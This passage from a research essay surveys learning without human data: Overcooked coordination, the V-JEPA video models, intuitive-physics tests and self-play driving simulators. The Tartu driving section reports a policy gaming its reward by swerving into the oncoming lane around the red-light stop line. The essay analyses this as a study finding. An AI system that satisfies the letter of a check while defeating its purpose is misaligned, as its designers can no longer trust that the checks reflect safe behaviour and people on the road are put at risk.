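The best evidence against the compromise comes from a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. The original study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), seemed to show that human data was necessary, because agents trained without it did very well with one another but far worse with a model of a human player.

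Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got a different result by varying the partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. They called this method fictitious co-play and tested the new agent with 114 people. Pairs with the new agent delivered more soups than pairs with an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred the new agent as a partner.

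The losing agent had the kind of small human sample that supporters of the compromise recommend. Its model of people came from half of a set of 25 recordings, each about four minutes long. But the agent learned only to play alongside that model, so the comparison doesn't show how well human-regularized self-play would have done.

The winning agent also got a sample of human behaviour during the game. It could see what its partner was doing, so if the partner came round the counter one way, it could go the other. This works well in a kitchen, where there are few options and a wrong guess wastes a second or two. It would work less well for a car that had to learn which side of the road to use by meeting oncoming traffic, because a wrong guess could cause a crash.

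Much of the benefit seems to have come from practice with clumsy partners. When the team left out the untrained and half-trained versions of the partners, deliveries with a model of a human player fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game. The 32 fully trained partners can demonstrate at most 32 complete conventions, or 5 bits' worth. An agent might learn to combine parts of them, but no population of practical size would include the standard keyboard layout by chance. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large number of partners.

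Human preferences also cause problems. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cooking game in which making onion soup is the most efficient way to score, so all the agent's practice partners make it. When a person decides to make tomato soup instead, an agent trained by fictitious co-play disrupts the plan. The agent could not have learned from the game's rewards that some people dislike onions.

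Later work has tried to cover more of the ways people play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a set of deliberately different conventions, still without human data. Its average score with people was higher than the 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. The people in the study followed several different conventions, so there was no single human way of playing for a small sample to reveal. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) chose difficult combinations of kitchen and partner for the agent to practise on, which improved its results with unfamiliar AI partners in five test kitchens. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a model on simulated partners to generate many styles of play, then adjusted it with a limited amount of human data.

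## What systems trained on raw video learn about artifacts

An agent that plays Hanabi or Diplomacy doesn't have to find the cards or armies in an image, because the game software supplies that information directly. A learner in the physical world gets only sensor readings, so it has to pick out kerbs, cups and doors before it can learn how people use them. Video seems a good source for this because, as *Position* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) points out, it captures information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. Levine's argument that language models copy concepts people have already worked out is a reason to expect less from video. So far, models trained on raw video have learned a good deal about what artifacts look like and how people handle them, but much less about simple physics.

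### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

V-JEPA 2, the model that Assran and colleagues built at Meta, learns by predicting summaries of the missing blocks in a clip. In symbols, its training minimises

‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁.

Here y is a clip, x is the same clip with some blocks removed, and Δ marks where those blocks were. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a copy of the encoder. The training software corrects E and P after each error, but it changes Ē only by moving it slowly towards E.

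To find out what the summaries contain, the team froze the encoder and trained a small network, called a probe, to classify videos from the encoder's vectors. On a test of recognising movements, the standard version with a billion weights scored 75.3%, while SigLIP2, an image model trained on captions, scored 49.9%. SigLIP2 was better at naming the objects in photographs, scoring 88.0% against 84.6%. Captions therefore still gave an advantage for categories that people name, though the models also differed in their other training data.

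A probe on V-JEPA 2 also predicted what a cook would do one second later. With the largest version of the model, its five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The best earlier system, which used a language model with eight billion weights, scored 27.6%. In one clip, V-JEPA 2 correctly predicted that the cook would wash the sink. In another, its guesses included putting down a packet of spices, but the packet contained tea. These predictions depend on what people usually do with sinks and packets, so they are some of the best evidence that a model learns something from raw video about what artifacts are for. But the test covers only kitchens, and accuracy falls when the model predicts further ahead.

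### From watching to moving a robot arm

Video alone doesn't show a model what its own movements would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second predictor, with about 300 million weights, on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each four-second clip came with measurements of the gripper's position, angle and opening. The predictor received the current image, these measurements and the next movement, and learned to predict the encoder's vectors for the following image.

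The robot then uses the predictor to plan:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns this photograph and the current camera image into vectors.
2. The software tries 800 possible movements in the predictor and measures how close each predicted result comes to the goal.
3. It samples new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this ten times.
4. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

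The team tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. Planning in summaries was also much faster than planning with generated video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, or about five minutes for a pick-and-place task of 18 movements. A model that generated video took four minutes per movement, or over an hour for the same task.

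These results support the idea that a learner can get most of its knowledge by watching and then needs only a little practice. But people steered the arm in the 62 hours of video, so the footage is human-generated data on the strict reading. People also broke the pick-and-place task into stages by supplying photographs of the object in the gripper and near its destination. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

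### Simpler models and AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, a co-author of V-JEPA 2, left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models of this kind. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and hired Michael Rabbat, another co-author, to lead that work.

*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026), to which LeCun and other AMI Labs researchers contributed, describes a simpler way of learning from video. The method has no predictor and no slowly updated copy of the encoder. It takes one full view of a clip and several cropped and recoloured views, discards 95% of the small patches in each, and uses the encoder to summarise the rest. One part of the loss pulls the summaries of a clip's views together. The other requires the summaries of different clips to spread out in a bell curve in every direction, so the encoder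 can't give every clip the same summary. This favours information that a learner can recover from many parts of a scene, much like the redundancy condition for natural latents.

Kuhn and colleagues trained LeVJEPA and V-JEPA 2 on the same videos for the same number of passes. LeVJEPA roughly matched or beat V-JEPA 2 at recognising objects while using 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. With equal computation, LeVJEPA scored lower on the movement test, at 40.4% compared with 42.5% for V-JEPA 2.

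Other successors address different weaknesses. V-JEPA 2.1 trains on the visible parts of a clip as well as the hidden ones, which gives it more precise information about where things are. However, *CascadeJEPA* (2026) finds that models in this family generally represent three-dimensional shape less well than models trained to match different views. To improve control, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the encoder, the predictor and a model of useful actions together. This raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps.

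### Objects seen from a child's head

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, far more than any child sees. SAYCam is a much smaller collection, recorded by head-mounted cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's recordings, without labels or speech. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), they report that the best networks performed on average about 70% as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recordings from the other two children gave similar results.

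Most things around a small child indoors are artifacts. In an earlier study, Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Lake (2020) tested networks of this kind on objects and places from the child's recordings, including chairs, doors, cribs and stairs. The networks had already formed features that separated many of these categories, and needed labelled examples only to connect the features with names. This is what Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, at least for objects that look distinctive.

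Bria Long and colleagues (2024) made BabyView, a later and larger collection of video from cameras worn on children's heads. They found that models recognized objects better when trained on more of this video, but still worse than models trained on images that people had selected. One reason may be that the video lacks variety, since a child sees the same few chairs thousands of times. As the car park example suggested, a model learns little about what chairs have in common from another hour with a familiar one.

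### Surprise at impossible events

Recognising a cup is different from knowing that it will fall if nothing supports it. Psychologists test this knowledge in babies by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes, and timing how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using pairs of videos that differed only in whether something impossible happened. For each video, the model predicted its own vectors for the coming frames, and its "surprise" was the distance between these and the vectors for the frames that followed. The model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50%.

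V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test and 66% and 62% on two other tests, while untrained networks scored close to 50%. A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorials also did better than chance on IntPhys. The training program contained no explicit notion of an object, so the model must have learned from the video that things usually continue to exist when they go out of sight.

The results varied with the kind of physics. On one test, smaller V-JEPA models were 98% accurate about whether objects had support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. They did not reliably outperform untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. This gap matters for artifacts because locks, gears and hammers all depend on one solid object blocking or pushing another.

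IntPhys uses simple scenes, and the high scores did not carry over to more realistic ones. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed scenes made in a video game engine, with shadows, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its videos come in sets of four, so that the same movement is possible in one scene and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight down an open path but not through a brick.

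| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not tested here | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's large advantage over the pixel model disappears on the harder test. Limited memory probably explains some of the drop, because many of these models process only a few seconds of video at a time and can lose track of a hidden object. But people found the test easy, and the models trained on human text did no better than those trained on video.

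In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether more suitable video would solve the problem. They trained V-JEPA on all 472 hours of SAYCam, which is filmed from a child's point of view, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same comparison, V-JEPA 2 scored 52% after training on more than 3,000 times as much video, and a model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. Neither the child's point of view nor the additional footage made much difference. Su and colleagues suggest that children may also need to connect what they see with their own movements. That would support Silver and Sutton's emphasis on acting, but the experiment doesn't test it.

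Even correct answers can be misleading, because surprise is usually averaged over the whole picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured surprise only there. They trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, which had grown to about 868 hours. Early in training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, and the model got 19 of these right only because of prediction errors elsewhere in the picture. The measures agreed much more often by the end of training. On whether objects move continuously, however, a model trained on SAYCam scored about 80% with the whole-picture measure but only 54% with the local one.

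A high surprise score may also just mean that something is hard to predict. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026), a preprint by three authors at secondary schools, tested V-JEPA 2 on a simple scene in which a ball drops towards either a solid platform or a hole. On average, V-JEPA 2's surprise score was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether there was a platform or a hole. It therefore gave a lower surprise score to a ball falling through a solid platform than to one landing on it. The result needs confirmation, but it shows how researchers could mistake a model's reaction to a certain kind of movement for knowledge of physics.

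Models do better in small worlds where they have seen nearly everything that can happen. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports higher surprise when objects suddenly jump to a new position in three simple simulated environments. A model of one workshop may therefore be easier to learn than a model of the whole human-made world.

### Reading charts without captions

Charts and printed words are artifacts made to carry information, so they should be especially hard to learn without language. David Fan, Shengbang Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained image models with up to seven billion weights on two billion web images without captions, and compared them with models trained to match the same images to captions. They connected each model to a language model and asked it questions about pictures, including some about text and charts.

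The models without captions improved faster as they grew, and the largest ones matched the caption-trained models overall. A model trained on only the 1.3% of images that showed things like charts, tables and documents did much better on the questions about text and charts than one trained on all the images.

This is strong evidence that a vision model doesn't need captions to learn the differences between letters or the heights of bars. But the language model that answered the questions had already learned what the letters meant and what a chart was for. The vision model is like the eavesdropper in Lerer and Peysakhovich's symbol game, who can learn which symbols are in use without learning what any of them means. The training images also depended on human-generated data, because the collection was originally built by matching captions to search terms and the selected images were full of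 writing.

Assran and colleagues obtained a similar result for video by connecting V-JEPA 2 to a language model. The combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, which was the best result for a model of its size. This shows that an encoder trained without language can provide the visual information a language model needs to answer questions about a scene. It does not show that the encoder alone has concepts such as debt or ownership.

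### Video generators and physical law

A model that generates video has to show what happens next, which makes its mistakes easier to see. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators on videos of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or followed curved paths, and then measured the movements in the generated videos.

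The generators became very accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of their training data. They also got better at new combinations of familiar objects as the training data became more varied. Outside the training range, their errors were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor a bigger model helped much. A generator trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators were copying the most similar training example instead of learning a general law. Similarity depended most on colour, followed by size, speed and shape.

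Most artifacts are easier to predict than this, because they spend nearly all their time in familiar conditions. A model could predict doors well from thousands of similar doors without learning the laws of mechanics. Its predictions would be less reliable for an unfamiliar machine, or when a small difference determines whether a machine works.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests generators on small differences of this kind. It uses 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures, such as a box just before or just past the point where it would tip off a table. Each generator received one picture at a time, with a neutral description of the possible outcomes, and had to show what happened next. It passed a pair only if it got both pictures right, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 11 generators scored 18.3%. A generator can score below chance by showing the same outcome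 for both pictures, which always fails the pair.

The team then moved the objects in equal steps, only one of which changed the outcome. The generators changed their predictions about as often on the steps that didn't change the outcome as on the one that did. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that changed the outcome and 15% of those that didn't, so the pictures contained the necessary information. When the prompt told the best generator what would happen, its score rose to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right outcome but couldn't predict it.

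The model trained on a great deal of text did best, but this is not clear evidence that the human record is needed, because the generators had also learned to follow text prompts and still did worse. The results show that training a model to produce convincing video does not reliably teach it what determines an outcome. The test included no models trained to predict summaries, so it can't show whether they would make the same mistakes.

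### Speech as something to observe

A camera with a microphone also records people talking. Speech is human-generated data, but it reaches a learner as unlabeled sound with no spaces between words. If a learner can work out the structure of a language from sound alone, a system that starts with physical observation might eventually gain access to much of what people know.

Kushal Lakhotia, Eugene Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) built a system of this kind in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*. A self-supervised network learns to turn short stretches of sound into vectors, which the software sorts into 50 to 200 groups. These groups serve as a learned alphabet, so each recording becomes a sequence of group numbers. A language model learns to predict the next number, and another network turns its predictions back into sound. The system can continue a recording in speech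 that sounds like English, although it was trained without transcripts.

AudioLM, which Zalán Borsos, Raphaël Marinier and colleagues described in 2022, extended the approach to about 60,000 hours of English recordings. It gave a real word a higher probability than a similar made-up one, such as "brick" over "blick", about 84% of the time for words that occurred in its training data. It gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore learn words and some grammar from sound, though AudioLM's grammar was weak.

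In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), Santiago Cuervo and Ricard Marxer estimated that the language ability of language models trained on speech improves up to 1,000 times more slowly with added computation than that of text models. A speech model has to separate the words from other sounds and qualities in the recording, such as the speaker's voice and the noise of the room, which writing leaves out.

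Audio alone doesn't connect words with things. Text doesn't either, yet a text model still learns a lot about stop signs from how people use words together, and an audio model with enough data could presumably do the same. A learner that also had a camera could connect words with what happens around it. This weakens the contrast between observing the world and reading what people say about it, because a system left to watch and listen in a city would, if it learned well enough, start to learn from the human record without anyone giving it a text.

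### Who points the camera

People choose what to film and how to frame it, so a model trained on video doesn't have to discover what is worth looking at. V-JEPA 2 benefited from further human selection, because a quarter of its training samples were still photographs from ImageNet, which people had collected by category. The model never saw the category names, but training on these photographs makes its ImageNet score weaker evidence of what a model can learn from video alone.

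Kuhn and colleagues trained a small version of LeVJEPA on eight long, unedited videos that people recorded while walking, which are closer to raw observation than selected videos are. After 12 hours on one ordinary graphics card, its accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories had risen from 8.9% to 25.2%. The model had learned something about objects from uncurated footage, although it remained far behind models trained on selected videos. Someone had still chosen the route and turned the camera towards things of interest.

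How people behave in front of the camera also affects what a model can learn. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes an experiment by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero with a simulated robot arm. When the arm moved evenly through all its possible positions, a model that saw only images recovered about 95% of the variation in the arm's joint angles. When the arm was pursuing a goal, the model never recovered more than 50%, because the arm visited only a narrow range of positions.

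People use artifacts to pursue goals, so they turn keys in locks and seldom try them in other holes. Videos of everyday life therefore show what a key is normally for but provide little evidence of what would happen if it were used differently. This bias helps a system predict ordinary behaviour, but to learn why a lock works, the system would need to see failures or try some keys itself.

### What a decoded category leaves out

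If a probe can pick out chairs or stop signs from a model's vectors, the vectors contain enough information to tell these objects apart from others. Colour and shape are enough for a probe to identify a stop sign. As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the category, let alone that it connects the sign with braking.

The same vectors can also be much more informative about a video's appearance than about whether its events are possible. Probes that Hristov and colleagues trained on V-JEPA 2 identified which of four visual styles a video had with about 98% accuracy, but distinguished possible events from impossible ones only 58% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one task may be harder than the other, but a test of appearance alone would have made the model look far more capable than it was.

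Knowing what an artifact does should change what a model predicts. The cooking test comes closest to checking this, because recognising a sink is not enough to predict what the cook will do with it. The design that Luo and colleagues used for physics would work for artifacts too. A model could watch two videos of a car approaching a junction, identical except that the light is red in one and green in the other. If it had learned what the light does, it should predict that the car will stop at the red light and drive on at the green. To rule out a simple reaction to the colour red, the test could also include a red light that faces a different road. A model that passed would know how drivers respond to traffic lights, but it might still not know that a driver who ignores one has broken a rule.

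## Driving learned in simulation without human drivers

Most driving simulators give the learner the locations of lanes, road edges and other vehicles, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. Its task is to drive across town without hitting anything, whereas a model that learns from video can recognize a stop sign without ever having to respond to one. Since 2025, several teams have trained drivers in such simulators with little or no human driving data. Their work is the fullest test so far of what a model can learn about a human-made environment by acting in it.

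### Learning to share the road

The largest of these projects is GIGAFLOW, a simulator that researchers at Apple built to train a driving policy entirely by self-play. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single neural network controls every road user, including trucks, bicycles and pedestrians. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

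Each agent starts at a random point on a map and has to reach one or more destinations. About three times a second, it chooses one of 12 combinations of accelerating, braking and steering. Because most driving is uneventful, the software discards about 80% of the experience and trains on the moments that went noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted. It also gives each agent random priorities, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Agents can't observe one another's priorities, so each has to learn to cope with all kinds of drivers.

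The agents learned to merge without being given a rule for it. In one test, an accident blocked every lane but one. After 100 million steps of training, cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another, but only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, they all got through reliably. Rewards for crashing less and getting through were enough to teach the cars to take turns, because taking turns serves both goals.

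When the results came out in 2025, the policy had the best scores on three driving benchmarks. It scored 94.7 against 88.3 for the best earlier system on CARLA, which uses invented towns, and 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, which uses scenes from recorded traffic. On Waymax, which also uses recorded scenes, it scored 99.2 against at most 94.3, although the Apple team devised that scoring formula. Each earlier system was specialized for one benchmark, whereas a single GIGAFLOW policy was tested on all three without training on any of them. None of the benchmarks measures how well the policy would coordinate with people, because even in the recorded scenes, a simple car-following formula controls the other cars once the test begins.

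Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents. They compare this with an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. However, for this test the team set the policy's priorities to safety, removed the random variation in how the cars handled, returned the traffic lights to their normal timing, and made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side. All 50 cars in each world also ran copies of the same policy. Agents trained by self-play in Hanabi did very well with copies of themselves but failed with other partners.

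There is some evidence that the policy drives like a person. It scored 0.62 on a test from the self-driving car company Waymo that measures how closely simulated traffic matches real recordings. The recordings themselves scored 0.72, and the best listed model trained on human driving scored 0.66. The 0.62 is less impressive because a policy that left every vehicle standing still scored 0.50.

### What people supplied to GIGAFLOW

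The policy never trained on human driving, but people gave it a good deal of information about roads:

- a map of the nearby lanes, with each lane's width and direction of travel, and the distance by road to the next destination
- the road's edges, the stop lines, and the state of the traffic lights
- a reward for staying near the middle of a lane, and a penalty for facing against its direction of travel
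- a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light
- smaller rewards and penalties for making progress, reversing, and accelerating or turning too sharply.

The map and the lane penalty together determine which side of the road the policy drives on. The training software randomly mirrored its maps, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy presumably practised both. Singapore, one of nuPlan's four cities, drives on the left, and a policy that does well there has learned to follow the lane directions on whatever map it receives.

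The policy also learned to obey traffic lights, but it had no chance to learn what they are for. Real lights coordinate a junction by stopping one stream of traffic while another moves. In GIGAFLOW, each light ran on its own random timer, so a green light didn't reliably mean that crossing traffic had a red one. Randomising the lights prevented the policy from memorising particular junctions, but it left the penalty for running a red light as the main reason to stop. The team could make the policy more likely to run red lights just by lowering the weight on that penalty. They also kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, because an agent that values early rewards more than later ones might take the penalty rather than wait longer.

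The policy committed almost no stop-sign violations on CARLA, but it is unclear whether training penalized them. The paper's main text mentions penalties for running "red lights or stop signs", while the detailed definition in its appendix covers only stop lines at red lights. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the low violation rate can't count as evidence that stopping at stop signs emerged from self-play.

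### Giving way in Tartu

The Tartu policies provide a cleaner test of stop signs. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen trained these policies in much the same way as GIGAFLOW's, on a map with 436 kilometres of lanes. They rewarded the policies for reaching waypoints and keeping to the lane, and penalised them for collisions, leaving the road and crossing red lights. Their map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Most of these signs in Tartu are yield signs, so they treated every line as a yield line and set no penalty for driving over one. The policies could observe the lines, but the training gave them no direct incentive to respond.

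To see whether the lines mattered, the researchers staged 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a line in front of it. In each, the cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. No cars collided, so the policy had learned to negotiate a junction. But the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, though the side-road car was required to. The researchers then hid the lines and repeated the test. The outcome changed in only one case, in which the side-road car gave way only when the line was hidden.

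Even without a penalty, the lines could have helped two cars that arrive together settle who goes first. A rule that the car facing the line waits would work, and so would the opposite rule. The policy apparently used other cues, such as the cars' speeds and positions. This works well when both cars run the same network, but it would work badly with a human driver on the main road, who expects the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among the policy's main failures.

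The same pattern appeared on CARLA, where scripted cars replaced the copies. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the policy had no other vehicle to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. In most of these violations, then, the policy broke the rule without causing the danger that stop signs are meant to prevent.

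Alternatively, the networks may have been too small to learn the rule. They had about 600,000 weights, a tenth as many as GIGAFLOW's. The main Tartu policy also trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. Sisask and colleagues recommend larger models and longer training, although size made little difference in their preliminary runs. More training could well reduce the dangerous cases, and might even lead the policies to use the lines to take turns going through junctions. But it's unlikely to make them stop at empty ones, because stopping takes time and earns no reward. A policy that was better at maximising its reward would be even less likely to stop there.

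### Lanes, crosswalks and red lights

The cars learned other rules to different degrees, depending on how closely those rules matched the rewards. In 128 scenarios, a car started in the wrong lane for its turn at a junction, and in 127 of them it moved to the correct lane before turning. It usually changed lanes early and gradually before right turns, but waited until the last one to three seconds before left turns. Turning from the correct lane keeps a car out of other cars' paths, so it could have learned some of this from collisions alone. The map and the lane rewards probably helped too.

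The crosswalk results show that a policy can avoid hitting pedestrians without following the rule to yield to them. When a pedestrian stood waiting to cross, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% and drove across ahead of the pedestrian in 15%. In the other 71%, it steered behind the pedestrian and kept going. This avoids a collision as long as the pedestrian keeps walking, as simulated pedestrians always did in training because they followed fixed paths. Real pedestrians sometimes stop or turn back, and a car passing close behind would frighten many of them even if it didn't hit them.

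Penalising the policy for running red lights had mixed results. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations on CARLA and traced about 84% to a difference in definitions. Their simulator penalised a car that touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy had learned to avoid the simulator's penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and around the end of the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction.

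A person who knows what a red light means would see that driving around the line is still running the light, but the policy had learned only the condition its designers wrote down. The designers could fix this by penalising any car that enters the junction on red, but other rules are harder to put into a reward. Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead.

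### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Daphne Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human driving data a self-play policy needs. Their method, spiced self-play, is a version of the human-regularized self-play that worked in Diplomacy. Results from SPACER, an earlier driving system of this kind, didn't show how much human data was needed. Its model of human driving was trained on all 500,000 scenes in Waymo's public collection, and its training also replayed the movements of real pedestrians and cyclists, so nobody could tell how much each source had contributed.

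Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network, τ, to imitate human drivers. They called it the anchor. For the 30-minute version, they used 200 recordings of about nine seconds each. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy, π, by self-play. It gained one point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road, with no reward for keeping to a lane. Training minimised

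L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E[D(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))].

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, where θ is the policy's weights. The second compares the anchor's probabilities for each action with the policy's, given the same observation o. It measures their difference with D, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over actions of τ · log(τ/π) and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. E averages this difference over the situations the policy encounters, and the team set λ, which scales the penalty, to 0.075.

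Suppose the anchor gives waiting at a junction a probability of 80% and going 20%. If the policy waits 70% of the time, D is only about 0.03. If it waits only 1% of the time, D is about 3.2, because the policy rarely does what people usually do. The formula used in Diplomacy swapped τ and π, so it mainly penalised actions that people rarely take.

The anchor, trained on 30 minutes of data, reached its destination without an accident in only 37% of scenes with replayed human traffic. So the policy had to learn most of its driving skill from self-play, which supplied 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of experience. The training run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

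The team tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table compares them with SMART, a leading model trained by imitation and then fine-tuned.

| Method | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached destination without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
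| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. A system trained to imitate 52 days of human driving had a rate of 1.6%. The share of at-fault collisions that were serious, changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, also fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. This is the best evidence so far that a small sample of human behaviour can make a self-taught driving system safer around people.

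The policies left the road about twice as often with human data as without it. With only ten minutes of human driving, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. With 30 minutes, collisions fell about as much as off-road driving rose, so the share of scenes without any incident barely changed. The anchor may partly explain the off-road driving, since it kept the policies close to a network that often leaves the road itself.

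### What the human sample taught

The human data seems to have taught the policy to drive patiently more than to follow conventions. With the data, the policy took an average of 64 steps of a tenth of a second to finish a scene, compared with 38 without it. It also kept farther from other cars and yielded more often at intersections. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the human data also reduced the policy's average deviation from the recorded human path, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways.

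Rushing comes from the reward, which is higher for reaching the destination sooner, so it isn't an alternative convention like driving on the left. A designer might have corrected some of it by adding a penalty for speed or sharp acceleration. The human sample was a useful and convenient way to supply preferences that the reward had left out. That is different from learning a group's arbitrary convention, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents did.

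The policy may already have had most of the information it needed to choose a side of the road. Each scene came from Waymo's recordings, which supplied the map and every road user's starting position and direction. Each road user's destination was where it had ended up in the recording about nine seconds later. A car that starts in the correct lane and has to reach a point further along it would usually have to leave the lane and come back to drive on the wrong side. This probably helps explain why even the policy without an anchor stayed fairly close to the human path from side to side.

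These scenes contain much more human-generated data than the phrase "30 minutes" suggests. The final policies used 50,000 scenes from about 125 hours of recorded traffic. When the team used only ten scenes with the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14%, compared with 0.7% for the full set. The policy never trained on the movements between each start and finish, so the scenes are less informative than full recordings. But a person chose every destination, so on the strict reading the destinations are human-generated data.

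The tests also overstate the policies' performance in some ways and understate it in others, and these effects are hard to separate. No test used live human drivers, and replayed drivers don't react, so they won't brake for a car that pulls out in front of them and may run into one that has stopped. The team counted at-fault collisions separately for this reason. They also selected the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. There the at-fault rate was 4.9% for self-play alone, 2.6% for self-play with 30 minutes of human driving, and 2.7% for imitation with 52 days, so the advantage over imitation almost disappeared. When scripted cars that react replaced the recordings in these scenes, adding the 30 minutes helped less, lowering the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

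Another comparison suggests why self-play still matters when human recordings are available. The team trained some policies among replayed human traffic, without self-play. Their at-fault collision rate was 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic, but rose to 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the same policy controlled all the cars. Replayed cars never change course in response to the policy, so it learns to avoid them but doesn't learn what to do when the other driver is also trying to avoid it.

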